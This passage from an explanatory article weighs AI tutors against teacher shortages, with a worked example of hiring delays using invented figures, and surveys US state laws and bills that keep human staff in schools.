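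All this happened while the pupils still had teachers. With fewer teachers, a lonely pupil would have fewer people to ask for help, and the remaining adults would need to recognise when a child's use of AI had become harmful. K-12 Dive reports that only 11 percent of teachers in the CDT survey had been trained to respond to harmful use. But 38 percent of students found AI easier to talk to than their parents, and some may be telling it things they would otherwise tell nobody.

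### When there is no teacher to replace

Defenders of AI teaching can fairly ask whether there is always a teacher for it to replace. Korchevskyi cites a UNESCO estimate that the world will need another 44 million teachers by 2030, all but 4.8 million of them outside Europe and North America. The United States also has some 56,000 unfilled teaching posts.

Many other American teaching jobs go to people who never trained to teach. When a district can't find a licensed teacher, it can apply for an emergency certificate for another adult, usually someone with a bachelor's degree and a clean background check. Oklahoma had more than 2,000 such teachers at the start of the 2023–24 school year, according to Education Week (2023). Mark Klaisner, who heads an association of school superintendents in Illinois, described the hiring standard as "can you find a pulse and a heartbeat" and had heard of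 a middle school where no teacher was properly certified for the subject they taught.

For pupils in that school, an AI tutor that explains algebra correctly could be an improvement, especially if the adult stays in the room. Software that advises human tutors has helped the least experienced ones most. The gains in Sierra Leone came from lessons led by teachers, so they are weaker evidence about classes without a teacher.

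The argument depends on what the school does next. If the software makes an empty post bearable, the school may stop trying to fill it. Suppose pupils learn 1 unit a year from a qualified teacher, 0.5 from software with a supervisor, and 0.2 from a series of substitutes. Over five years, a post that would otherwise stand empty for one year gives:

- substitutes for one year, then a teacher: 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 units
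- software for one year, then a teacher: 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 units
- software for three years, then a teacher: 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 units

With these invented figures, the software helps only if it delays hiring by less than about seven months. In a village that would never have found a teacher, the software can't delay hiring, so it is better than nothing for as long as it works. The case for AI is therefore strongest where teacher shortages are worst, and much weaker in an American district that could raise teachers' pay.

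To settle the matter, researchers would have to take schools with similar vacancies, randomly give some of them AI tutors, and spend several years tracking test scores and how soon each school hired someone. Nobody seems to have done this.

### Laws that keep people in schools

By June 2026, legislators in 27 American states had introduced 71 bills that year on AI in teaching, and 11 had become law, according to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026). Most of the bills it describes deal with teaching pupils about AI or drafting guidance. A few laws and proposals protect human staff.

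| Measure | Status | What it requires | Role it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2148 | Law from January 2027 | Public school staff must be human beings | Protective and custodial |
| Oklahoma, SB 1734 | Law; district policies due before 2027–28 | Educators direct the use of AI, which can't be the main basis for grades, discipline or placement | Instruction and selection |
| Illinois, HB 1859 | Signed in August 2025 | Community colleges can't replace teaching staff with AI | Instruction, for adults |
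| New York City | In force for 2026–27 | No generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade | Instruction, for younger pupils |
| South Carolina, H.5253 | Proposed | AI can't replace licensed teachers in core lessons or grading | Instruction and selection |
| New York State, A.11662 | Proposed | AI can't be the main instructor, and a certified educator supervises its use | Instruction and supervision of learning |

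California's law was originally broader and would have let teachers refuse to use any educational software. The Small Schools Association objected that pupils whose teachers opted out could miss materials, and that disabled pupils depend on such systems. EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* reports that legislators dropped the broader parts over worries about how they would work. The remaining text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), defines school employees and contractors as "natural persons" and lists counsellors, nurses, psychologists and social workers along with teachers, so a school can't appoint a chatbot as its counsellor.

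The law protects instruction much less. The California Federation of Teachers supported the bill because software had replaced every teacher at Alpha's two private schools in the state, and it wanted to keep that model out of public schools. But Alpha's guides are natural persons, and a public school with similar guides could let software do all the explaining and still obey the law, though California's separate rules on teaching credentials would probably be an obstacle. The law also doesn't apply to private schools.

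Illinois first restricted AI instruction in community colleges, whose students are mostly adults and least need an adult's supervision. The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says* quotes a state representative who thought the law too vague to work. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Student Educational Technology Rights Act*, would require school districts to bar teachers from grading with AI.

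The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (2026) covers more roles than the others and includes private schools and virtual classrooms. It would also ban humanoid robots from teaching, supervising or counselling pupils, with exceptions for robotics courses like Salamanca's. But two of its rules could do harm. Schools could use AI only under a certified educator's direct supervision, so a school that could not find one would have neither a teacher nor the software. Schools would also have to delete pupils' conversations with AI after each session, which protects privacy but would prevent a teacher from looking back over a week of messages and seeing that a child was in trouble.

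Federal officials are relying on persuasion. Linda McMahon, the education secretary, has visited Alpha's school in Austin and says that AI "cannot replace a teacher in the classroom". She also says her department hasn't really discussed regulation, according to IANS's *AI cannot replace teachers, says US Education Secretary* (2026). The department has made AI, including AI tutors, a priority for school grants. Korchevskyi reports that members of the public warned the department that pupils would spend less time with teachers. The department agreed that the human side of learning mattered but did not change the text.

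Neither the Californian law nor the New York bill limits how many pupils one adult may look after. A district could put one certified teacher in charge of fifty children at screens and comply with both. Williamson and colleagues want states to cap class sizes so that teachers don't need software to keep pupils quietly occupied. A cap would protect the supervision of learning and the protective role more directly than a rule about who counts as an employee, but it would remove most of the savings that make replacing teachers attractive.
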